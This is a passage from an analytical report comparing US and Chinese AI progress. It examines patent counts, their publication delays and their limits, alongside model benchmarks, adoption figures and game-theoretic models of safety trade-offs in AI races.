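The six largest patent owners, SoftBank, Tencent, Ping An, Baidu, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and State Grid, hold 12,369 patent families. Of the six, only Baidu appears in the list of models for 2025, with a single entry. An insurance group like Ping An or a power company like State Grid has little reason to build a frontier model. Of the five organisations with the most notable models in 2025, only Google and Alibaba are among the 25 largest patent owners.

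The model counts are also flawed. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, based on advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. A developer that releases many versions will score higher than one that releases a single excellent model, which may help OpenAI. The list can also omit strong companies. It includes no Tencent models for 2025, yet by October 2026 one of Tencent's models was among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies.

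So the table shouldn't be used to rank laboratories, but the mismatch at the top is too large for a few debatable choices to explain. Adding three or four Tencent models would not make patents a good guide to who builds frontier models.

Google is the obvious counterexample. It has produced more notable models since 2014 than any other organisation, and IFI Claims ranks it first in generative AI patent applications for 2025, both worldwide and in the United States. Microsoft and Nvidia also rank high on both measures over the longer period, so a frontier developer evidently can patent heavily if it chooses to.

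These companies were all large before the present boom. They sell many products whose features a competitor could visibly copy, and Google has been involved in the phone industry's patent disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic are younger and sell mostly access to their models. The patent count may therefore reflect a company's age and line of business more than the quality of its models.

The gap between Google's and OpenAI's patent counts supports this view. Google had 1,672 AI applications in 2025 by IFI Claims' count, about 48 times as many as OpenAI, but OpenAI had more notable models that year. Samsung had more applications than either, with 2,162. IFI Claims' examples of Google's filings include a conversational agent and a system for routing requests between models. These inventions are useful, but a rival would not learn from them how Google trained its best model.

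Google's patent on the transformer shows that the patent record can include frontier inventions. The claim that frontier capability lies outside the record is much stronger for the models of the past few years than for those of 2017.

American AI patent totals have also stopped rising with capability. Digital Science's *IFI CLAIMS* (2026), a press release on the same data, reports that American AI patent grants were about 7% lower in 2025 than in 2023. Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that, over roughly the same period, the share of cybersecurity problems that AI agents could solve rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. Grants reflect applications filed several years earlier, so the dip alone proves little, but IFI Claims finds that American applications have levelled off too.

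### How the two countries compare on other measures

If patents are a poor guide to the frontier, other national statistics are a natural alternative. The statistics here come from Stanford HAI, except the investment figures, which Lynch reports, and the patent range, which spans the counts discussed earlier.

| Measure | United States | China | Who leads, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI patents, recent years | — | — | China, about 3 to 11 times |
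| Share of AI research papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | China, 2.4 times |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | China, 1.6 times |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | United States, 1.1 times |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | United States, 1.7 times |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | United States, 12 times |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | United States, 23 times |

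China leads in patents, research papers and total citations, but not in models, data centres or private investment. Its research lead seems to narrow or reverse as the measure gets more selective, since the United States still has slightly more of the 100 most-cited papers. China's share of those rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, so the American lead may not last. The paper counts cover only publications in English, and the database gives no country for 39% of them.

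Several of the American leads are also weaker than they look. The count of data centres puts China behind Germany (529) and the United Kingdom (523), which is implausible as a ranking of AI capacity. A small server hall counts as much as a campus with its own power station, just as a trivial patent counts as much as one on the transformer. Private investment figures leave out Chinese government funds, which invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023.

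Computing power is closer to what a frontier developer needs. According to an estimate used by Stanford HAI, the world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025. Nvidia designed over 60% of that capacity. Google and Amazon designed much of the rest, and Huawei had a small but growing share. These figures don't show where the chips run, though American export controls limit what Nvidia can sell to China. Chip designers also depend on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

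American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI, but it can't fully confirm this for recent years because American developers no longer publish how much they use. Its estimates of carbon emissions give a rough sense of scale. Training DeepSeek's V3 model emitted about 597 tons of carbon dioxide, while training xAI's Grok 3 emitted about 59,200, almost a hundred times as much. The ratio of compute could be quite different, since the two companies used different chips and sources of electricity.

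None of these inputs is a measure of capability. Given how unequal they are, one might expect Chinese models to be far behind.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Lynch reports that as of March 2026, Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7%. The United States and China had traded first place several times since early 2025.

It is easy to misread a percentage like this. Earlier editions of the AI Index took the figure from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, and the 2.7% appears to come from there too. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The leading models have ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. The chance that people prefer the higher-rated model is

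1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference in rating ÷ 400)),

which comes to about 56% for a difference of 40 points. People would prefer the Chinese model's answer 44% of the time. The percentage itself means little, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without a single vote changing.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3% in October 2026, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. They had put it at about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Their series clearly measures something different from Lynch's, which already stood at 2.7% in March, so the two should not be combined into one trend.

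Scores are also hard to relate to policy, for which time is the more useful unit. The two are connected by the speed at which the leader improves:

lag in months ≈ score gap ÷ points the leader gains per month.

A three-point gap in scores represents a lag of three months if the leader gains one point a month, and six weeks if it gains two. On a test that the best models have almost mastered, the leader has few points left to gain, so a small gap may represent a long lag.

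Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily, a state newspaper, that Chinese models used to be two to three years behind and are now two to three months behind. The article gives no method for the estimate. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated a longer lag by measuring how long Chinese models took to match each level that American models had reached on its capability index. The lag had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months.

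Epoch AI's estimate has a clearer method, but it predates DeepSeek's latest release. The lag in late 2026 is probably months, perhaps fewer than seven. All these comparisons cover only released models, so they exclude any stronger ones that developers on either side are withholding.

Patent counts show China several times ahead of the United States, while the best available comparisons of models show China slightly behind. Someone who relied on patents could therefore conclude that the United States must catch up, when its developers are still ahead.

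### Who uses AI

A country can have the best AI model without getting the most use out of AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that use matters more for national power. He is writing about general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity, which raise productivity only after firms in many industries have adopted them.

Ding's main evidence is historical. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, which relied on a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. It didn't, and Ding argues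 that this was because computing spread more widely through the American economy.

For AI, this suggests that a few months' lead at the frontier matters less than a good supply of people who can put existing models to work. Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that indicators like patents therefore overstate its power.

Ding's argument rests on only a handful of industrial revolutions. Electricity took decades to spread because factories had to be rebuilt around it, while a company can start using a new model the day it comes out. The theory also concerns economic growth over decades. If a frontier model gave its owner a sudden military advantage, or greatly sped up the development of the next model, being first could matter a great deal before adoption caught up. People could keep adopting existing models during a slowdown, so how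 much a country would give up by slowing frontier development depends partly on whether adoption matters more than being first.

Adoption is hard to compare. Lynch reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, but also that the United States ranks 24th in the world, at 28.3%. The two figures can hardly be on the same scale. A worldwide figure of 53% seems unlikely if only 23 countries are above 28.3%, and even Singapore, where adoption is unusually high, is at 61%.

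The estimates for China differ even more. A Microsoft report from January 2026, which gives the same 28.3% for the United States, puts China at about 16%. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft relies largely on data from its own products, which probably miss a lot of Chinese use, while a survey may count people who have tried a chatbot once. The United States is well ahead of China in Microsoft's estimates, but behind if one compares Microsoft's American figure with the Chinese survey's.

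Developers' choices are another clue. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October 2026, with about 85 trillion tokens, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third with about 55 trillion, according to China Daily. These figures show demand for Chinese models outside the laboratories that made them, but not that the models are the most used overall, because customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often buy directly from those companies. Cheap models also attract jobs that consume a lot of text, which raises their token counts.

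Lynch notes that China also leads in installations of industrial robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the broader pattern to constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus, which have pushed Chinese developers to compete along "other axes of progress".

Patents may be more useful here than at the frontier. WIPO connects State Grid's filings with running the grid more efficiently, predicting when equipment will fail and planning new infrastructure. It also notes that utilities, telecommunications firms and manufacturers have joined software companies among the leading applicants. One newcomer is Bosch, the German engineering company, with 368 generative AI patent families. When a power company files hundreds of such applications, its engineers have at least been thinking in detail about how to use AI in their own work. If Ding is right, that matters more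 to a country's economy than another chatbot would.

So some patents that look irrelevant in a contest over frontier models, such as State Grid's, may be decent evidence in a contest over adoption. They don't prove adoption, because a patent doesn't require a working product and State Grid, as a state-owned company, has the incentives to file that the sceptics describe. A better test would match the patents to operating records and check, for instance, whether regions with more filings have fewer power cuts.

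### Inventions that the law keeps secret

Some inventions are missing from the counts because a government has blocked their publication. In the United States, the patent office screens new applications and shows sensitive ones to the defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order under a 1951 law. While the order lasts, the applicant may not disclose the invention, and the office does not publish the application or grant a patent. Orders last a year, and agencies can renew them indefinitely.

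About 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s, across all fields of technology. The government doesn't disclose how many involve AI, but even if all of them did, they would equal less than 1% of the American AI patents in Fang and colleagues' count. Secrecy orders therefore can't explain the American deficit in patents. They could still hide a few inventions of great military importance, since those are the ones the agencies look for.

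China's Patent Law has similar rules. The state separately handles inventions that affect national security, and a military patent office handles those for national defence. Patents on these inventions can be granted in secret, so they don't appear in the public databases that researchers use. China does not appear to publish an official total comparable to the American one, so it is impossible to say which country's patent count leaves out more inventions.

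Anyone of any nationality who makes an invention in China must also pass a confidentiality review before filing for a patent abroad. An applicant who skips the review loses the right to a Chinese patent on that invention. The United States likewise requires a licence to file abroad in the first six months after an American application. Most inventions pass easily, but a refusal keeps an invention out of the count of international patent families.

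Both systems apply only to inventors who approach a patent office. The government has no application to suppress if a laboratory keeps its training methods as trade secrets or a military programme never files.

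## Whether patent data arrive in time to be useful

Even when a company patents an AI invention, it may not appear in the counts for years. The patent office usually waits 18 months before publishing an application, examiners may take years longer to decide on it, and compiling databases and reports adds further delay. Three-year-old data are still useful for tracking a trend over a decade, but not for judging who has the better models this year.

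### From the laboratory to publication

The delay between research and filing is probably the shortest, because an inventor who waits can lose the patent. In China, if two applicants claim the same invention, the patent goes to whoever filed first (China Justice Observer, *Patent Law of China (2020)*, 2020, Article 9). Publishing before filing is also risky, because Article 24 excuses an earlier disclosure only in a few cases, such as a paper at a prescribed academic conference, and only for six months. No public record shows when a laboratory first had an idea, so nobody can reliably compare this delay across countries.

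The law sets the next delay. The US patent office (USPTO) must publish an application promptly once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing date the applicant relies on. The period is the same in Europe (EPO, *Publication of application*), for international applications (WIPO, *Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT)*), and in China (CNIPA, *What is the earlier publication?*, 2014). CNIPA says the system saves the office work and gives applicants time to judge an invention's worth before paying for a full examination.

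The 18-month wait before publication runs from the priority date, so filing abroad later doesn't restart it. WIPO schedules international publication for the first Thursday after the wait ends. For Google's transformer application, the wait ended on Friday 23 November 2018, and WIPO published the application on Thursday 29 November.

Applicants can ask for earlier publication. The American office then publishes as soon as it can, but the process takes about 14 weeks, according to USPTO's *Request for Early Publication*. The European office publishes early if the applicant has paid the filing and search fees and the documents have no formal defects. China's law also allows early publication, according to WIPO's *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*. If Chinese applicants use this option more than American ones, their recent applications will reach the counts sooner, and China's lead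 will look larger in the newest data than it is.

The United States also lets some applicants avoid publication at 18 months. USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* explains that the applicant must make the request when filing and certify that it has not filed, and will not file, for the same invention in any country or system that publishes at 18 months. An applicant who is undecided about filing abroad does not qualify. An applicant who later files abroad must withdraw the request first or tell the office within 45 days of the foreign filing, or the office treats the American application as abandoned.

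An application of this kind becomes public only if the office grants a patent. If the applicant abandons it before then, the method can remain a trade secret, which might suit a frontier laboratory that has not decided between a patent and secrecy. WIPO counts families at publication, so its American totals omit these applications until they are granted and never include those that fail. The number of missing families is uncertain, but they are all domestic, so the American count of international patent families is unaffected.

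### From publication to the yearly report

The wait between publication and grant varies much more. For the transformer patent, it was 11 months in the United States, four years at the European Patent Office and almost five in Canada. Asia IP reports that Chinese invention patents take two to three years from filing to grant, which would mean that most of those granted in 2024 were filed in 2021 or 2022. China's 74.2% share of AI patents granted in 2024, the newest figure in the AI Index, therefore mostly reflects inventions from before the release of ChatGPT.

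Compiling the data adds further delay. Stanford HAI warns of "notable delays" in patent data, and its April 2026 edition stops at 2024. Patents granted that year therefore appeared in it 16 to 27 months after they were granted. WIPO works faster, and its mid-2026 report on generative AI used data from March 2026, so it could include everything published up to the end of 2025.

Suppose a company filed a first application on a generative AI method on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and received a patent in 2025.

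| Step | Date | Months since filing |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | 30 November 2022 | 0 |
| Publication | About the end of May 2024 | 18 |
| Grant | During 2025 | 25 to 37 |
| WIPO reports on families published in 2024 | Mid-2026 | About 43 |
| AI Index reports on patents granted in 2025 | Spring 2027 | About 53 |

The last row assumes that Stanford HAI keeps to its present schedule. Evidence of the patent's influence would also take time. According to Stanford HAI, most AI patents are first cited two to three years after publication, which for this one means by mid-2026 or mid-2027.

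### How much AI changes in the meantime

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). This improvement took eight months, less than half the usual 18-month wait for a patent application to be published. If OpenAI had applied in March for a patent on a method behind it, the application would normally stay secret until September 2027.

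The delay is also long compared with the gap between the two countries' best models. China's are probably less than seven months behind America's, so an application published today dates from a time when the ranking may have been different.

Patent data can even give a wrong picture of which technology matters. Among the generative AI patent families published in 2023, WIPO assigned 2,370 to generative adversarial networks, an older design used mainly for images, and only 881 to large language models, although ChatGPT had been in use for a year by the end of 2023. Most of these publications came from applications filed between mid-2021 and mid-2022, and they matched the state of the field at that time fairly well. By 2025, families for language models outnumbered those for the older design by nearly three to one.

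Old data do less harm where change is slow. China's share of new AI patents rose by only about four percentage points from 2023 to 2024. An estimate of this year's share based on two-year-old data might be wrong by several percentage points, but it would still show the right country as the largest source of patents. Old data are probably also adequate for broad questions about adoption, such as whether power companies are starting to patent uses of AI.

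### Why the latest years seem to fall

Charts of patent applications by filing date often show a sharp but false drop at the end, because patent offices haven't yet published the most recent applications.

Suppose AI patent applications in a country grow by 20% a year, and an analyst downloads the data on 31 March 2026. Only applications filed by the end of September 2024 are at least 18 months old on that date.

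| Filing year | Actual applications | Visible on 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 2025 | 1,440 | 0 |

The chart would show a 10% fall in 2024 and a collapse in 2025, although applications grew throughout. In practice, a few 2025 applications would appear because they were published early, so the error would be harder to notice than if the count were zero. A chart of *granted* patents sorted by filing date would have the same problem for longer, and it would favor whichever country's patent office decides faster.

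The simplest correction is to leave out the incomplete years. Another is to sort by publication date, as WIPO does in its chart of generative AI patent families. Sorting by publication date removes the false drop, but each bar then shows what companies were filing about 18 months earlier.

Analysts can also scale up the incomplete years:

estimated applications = applications visible so far ÷ share normally visible by this stage.

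For 2024 in the example, dividing 900 by 0.75 gives the correct total of 1,200. The method depends on applicants behaving as they did before, and it becomes unreliable when the visible share is small. If 10% of applications normally appear early, the analyst would see 144 for 2025 and correctly estimate 1,440. If early publication had risen to 20% without the analyst knowing, the analyst would see 288 and estimate 2,880, twice the true total.

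None of these corrections can reveal a sudden change by one applicant. SoftBank's many filings from 2023 became public only in 2025. At the end of 2024, an analyst would have ranked Japan fourth by number of patent families, behind South Korea, even though the applications that later moved it to third were already a year old. The analyst could not have predicted those applications from past publication patterns.

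### The surge that WIPO expected

In its 2024 report, which covered publications up to 2023, WIPO correctly predicted that the interest following ChatGPT would produce more patent filings, which would become visible after the usual 18 months. Its 2026 update showed that generative AI patent families rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025.

The patent count doubled in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release set off the increase. In 2024 it had grown only about 35%, below the average of about 45% a year from 2017 to 2023, so someone who looked only at the patents at the end of 2024 could have concluded that the boom was weakening. Many of that year's publications came from applications filed before ChatGPT existed, and companies needed time to write new ones.

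WIPO's forecast was sensible, but WIPO based it on a public event and a known publication delay rather than on patents. The later count confirmed that the event had the expected effect. By 2025 nobody needed patent data to know that companies were investing heavily in generative AI. The forecast was also for the world total, so we can learn little from its success about whether patents can predict which country will lead. A harder test would be to forecast from the patents themselves, before other evidence made the answer obvious.

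### Forecasting how fast a technology improves

Some researchers have tried to predict emerging technologies from patent citations instead of patent totals. *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation* (2012) groups patents by how often later patents in each field cite them. A new group may be an emerging technology. In a test on past data, the method identified a field that the American patent office later recognised as a separate class.

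A more ambitious method estimates how fast a technology's performance will improve. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, worked on an early version with a horizon of more than ten years, against which a delay of a year or two matters little. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, refined it. They assume steady exponential growth, as in Moore's law for computer chips:

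performance after *t* years = starting performance × e^(*kt*).

The aim is to estimate *k*, the technology's improvement rate, from the position of its patents in the US patent citation network. Technologies with more central patents tend to improve faster, perhaps because they draw on advances in many other fields.

To measure a patent's centrality, the researchers count the chains of citations that pass through it. If four chains connect it to earlier patents and five connect it to later ones, 20 chains pass through it. They then shuffle the citations 1,000 times, keeping the number of citations between each pair of fields and years the same, and check whether the patent is more central than it would be by chance. Finally, they rank it from 0 to 1 against other patents granted in the same year. These steps keep patents from looking important just because they are older or belong to fields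 with long reference lists.

A new patent has not been cited yet, so the researchers use the average centrality of the patents it cites, which is known from the start. They still have to wait for the patent itself.

They fitted a formula to 30 technologies whose improvement other researchers had measured directly. Apart from a correction for statistical spread, it is

*k* ≈ e^(6.22 × average centrality − 4.97).

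An average centrality of 0.5 gives a *k* of about 0.16, so performance doubles roughly every four and a half years. At 0.7, *k* is about 0.54 and the doubling time is 15 months.

Centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates among the 30 technologies, a good fit for a single predictor. Using only patents up to a given year, Triulzi and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula to 15 randomly chosen technologies and tested it on the other 15. The relationship was stable. Still, 30 technologies is a small sample, and over a third of the variation remains unexplained.

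*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended the method to 1,757 technologies, which cover nearly everything patented in the United States. The number of patents in a technology was a poor guide to how fast it improved. In the 30-technology data, for instance, wind power has more patents than MRI scanning (2,493 against 1,769) but has improved much more slowly. This research is the best argument for forecasting with patents, but it is also evidence against judging progress by the number of patents.

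### Whether the method works for modern AI

Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, applied the method to 19,978 American AI patents, using data up to September 2020. AI has no agreed measure of performance, so they could not properly test their estimates and instead judged whether the results were plausible.

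The estimate for natural language generation looks very good in hindsight. The field, which produced ChatGPT two years later, had the highest rate of all, with a *k* of 1.96, which implies that performance multiplies about sevenfold every year. For computer vision *k* was 0.47, or a doubling about every 18 months. Rezazadegan and colleagues cite the generative AI boom as support for their result. The patents were older than the boom, but the study came out in 2024, when generative AI was already famous, so the ranking is weaker evidence than it would have been if they had published it in 2020.

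Another estimate, which rated neural networks and deep learning below average among AI techniques, looks poor. Rule-based machine learning, in which a program learns many local rules instead of one overall model, ranked first. Rezazadegan and colleagues argued that deep learning's growing demand for computing power might slow its progress, but the language models that have advanced so quickly since then are deep neural networks. The researchers point out that they rated deep learning as a technique, separately from its uses in language and vision. That is fair, but a government that relied on the ranking would still have backed the wrong technique.

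The method has a decent record on technologies in general but is unproven on modern AI. Part of the problem may be that AI researchers don't patent some of their work. Rezazadegan and colleagues note that nobody patented backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, and that companies have released important tools as open-source software.

### A field's speed and a country's lead

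Even a perfect estimate of how fast AI improves would not show which country is ahead. The method pools patents from inventors everywhere to estimate one rate of improvement for the whole field, and Chinese and American laboratories can both draw on that improvement. Rezazadegan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a technology's rate of improvement depends more on how well it uses advances made elsewhere than on the effort put into it, including government spending.

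The rate does show how much a given lag would cost. If two countries improve at the same rate, then

leader's performance ÷ follower's performance = e^(*k* × lag in years).

The study's estimates imply that a six-month lag would put the leader about 2.7 times ahead in natural language generation and 1.3 times ahead in computer vision. But analysts need other evidence, such as tests of the models themselves, to determine who is behind and by how long.

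Calculating the centrality of Chinese and American patents separately may not compare the two countries fairly, because the network contains only US patents. The reasoning is that inventors usually patent important inventions in the United States eventually. That is a weak assumption for Chinese AI, because inventors in China patent so little of their work in the United States.

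## How beliefs about a rival's progress affect a race

A patent count can affect a race even if it says little about actual progress, because governments and companies act on what they believe about a rival. American officials who think China is catching up might speed up, give up or look for an agreement, and it isn't obvious which. Researchers have tried to predict the response with simple mathematical models, several designed with AI in mind.

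### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

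A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader has chosen a safety level *s*. If the laggard accepts defeat, it can expect *s* × (1 − enmity). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − lead. It would then win, so *s* − lead is also roughly what it can expect from overtaking. Overtaking pays if

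*s* − lead > *s* × (1 − enmity), or more simply *s* > lead ÷ enmity.

So if the leader takes more care than lead ÷ enmity, the laggard has a reason to overtake it. The leader also has no reason to take less care, since it would win anyway and would only be adding risk. This gives the formula in the paper:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

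| Enmity | Risk with a lead of 0.1 | Risk with a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |

In this model the danger comes from a close race, because a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. But the model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the team with the higher score always wins, that precautions always slow a team down, and that no team can decide to stop.

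### What the rivals know

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. They assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. The maximum matters because a team that drops every precaution gains only 1 point. If the maximum is 1, a reckless team can always catch up with a fully careful one, but if it is 3, the gap is too wide almost half the time.

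For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers know much more about their own abilities and can test each other's released models, so the last two columns are more relevant.

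In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, whether secrecy or openness is safer depends on the maximum possible capability and the enmity between teams. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. When teams know both capabilities, they take big risks if they are closely matched. If the maximum capability is high, two teams are more often closely matched than both weak, so openness is more dangerous. If enmity and the maximum capability are both low, openness can be safer. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that more information increases the danger, which overstates their results.

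### When luck matters

Ten years later, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. The better-placed state no longer wins for certain. Its chance is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead in score)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a decisiveness of 1, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time, so cutting corners to gain 0.1 is hardly worth it. With a decisiveness of 50, the same state wins 99% of the time, and a small gain is worth a lot of risk. As decisiveness rises without limit, the leader's safety approaches the formula from the earlier paper.

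In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, telling states about each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. In a highly decisive race between bitter rivals, the second effect is stronger and information raises the risk. In a less decisive race, information lowers it. In a simulated example with an enmity of 0.9, information began to raise the risk at a decisiveness of about 6, at which a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

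They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. That would favour openness at first and secrecy later. Nobody has measured decisiveness for frontier AI, so we can't use the model to tell whether better information about Chinese and American capabilities would make today's race safer or more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version of the race is probably closer to AI, where several developers run risky experiments at the same time.

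Four cases from the Cold War illustrate the model. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and the United States, which had given its own programme low priority, put a satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and didn't set off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons but are known to be far behind have chosen to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fourth case, the missile race of the late 1950s, began with a mistake, which makes it the most relevant to patent counts.

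### Acting on a mistaken belief

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. If Khrushchev wanted the Americans to give up, he failed, and they built missiles quickly instead. By 1961, when the Americans learned that the estimate was wrong, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

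Similarly, American scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

Correcting the mistake didn't end either race. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned how few the Soviet Union had. The Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to a historical account that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. Better information about a rival might therefore prevent a race but not stop one that already has its own budgets and supporters.

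The models don't properly cover mistakes like these. Armstrong and colleagues assume that what a team knows about capabilities is correct, and they list uncertain information among their omissions. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for ignorance, but the states in their model start with the same accurate beliefs about the distribution of capabilities. They mention only in passing that overestimating a rival can lead a state to invest too much in speed.

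One can still add a false belief to the first model to see what might happen. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the United States actually leads China by 0.4, and China knows this.

| What the United States believes | Its safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It leads by 0.4 (correct) | 0.8 | 20% |
| It leads by 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| It trails by 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |

The United States wins in all three cases, but a mistake about China's progress makes its victory far more dangerous. The most dangerous belief is that the two countries are nearly level. A bigger mistake could make the victory safer, because the United States would see nothing to gain from cutting corners to catch up if it believed that it trailed by more than 0.5.

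This exercise goes beyond the model's assumptions, and the results would change if China knew that the United States was mistaken and adjusted its own safety. It still suggests that, if patent counts directly measured capability, a Chinese lead of between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1 would be more a reason for the United States to give up than to hurry. People who cite the counts as a reason to race must think that the gap is much smaller than the ratio, or that the United States can close it.

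### When states can also pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The other main quantities are the capability gap, the winner's advantage *W* and the cost of catastrophe *C*, measured against the value of winning safely.

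A simplified case shows how these interact. Suppose the state that is behind would certainly win if it alone raced, and certainly lose if both paused. Racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and pausing is worth 1 − *W*, so pausing is better if

*C* > (*W* − 0.15) ÷ 0.15.

When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the state should pause if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser keeps some of the benefits (*W* = 0.7), the threshold falls to about 3.7.

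In the full model, both states race if they fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause whatever the other does. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the trailing state races.

Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on perceptions and argue that fear of catastrophe is growing. If they are right, beliefs about the technology could matter as much as beliefs about the rival. A government that thought superintelligence might kill everyone would have little reason to consider how many patents China holds. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. They chose the 15% figure themselves, based on surveys of experts.

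*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A country's security is its own capability minus some fraction of its rival's, so an extra unit of capability adds the same security whether the rival is far ahead or far behind. In this model, new information about the rival's level would therefore not change a country's behaviour. Patent counts can affect its behaviour only if this formula is wrong, or if the counts change how hostile the rival seems.

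Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating and that the real problem is trust. They assume that states are rational and know what superintelligence could do, because the case for racing depends on the same assumptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives more weight to the state that is behind. If that state isn't very capable, or the rivalry is only moderate, it waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, but if it is close behind a bitter rival, it may take the risk sooner.

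The main disagreement is over whether the size of the gap between rivals affects their behaviour. Most of these models imply that it does, and that a race is more dangerous when rivals believe they are nearly equal than when they believe either side has a large lead.

### Patent races

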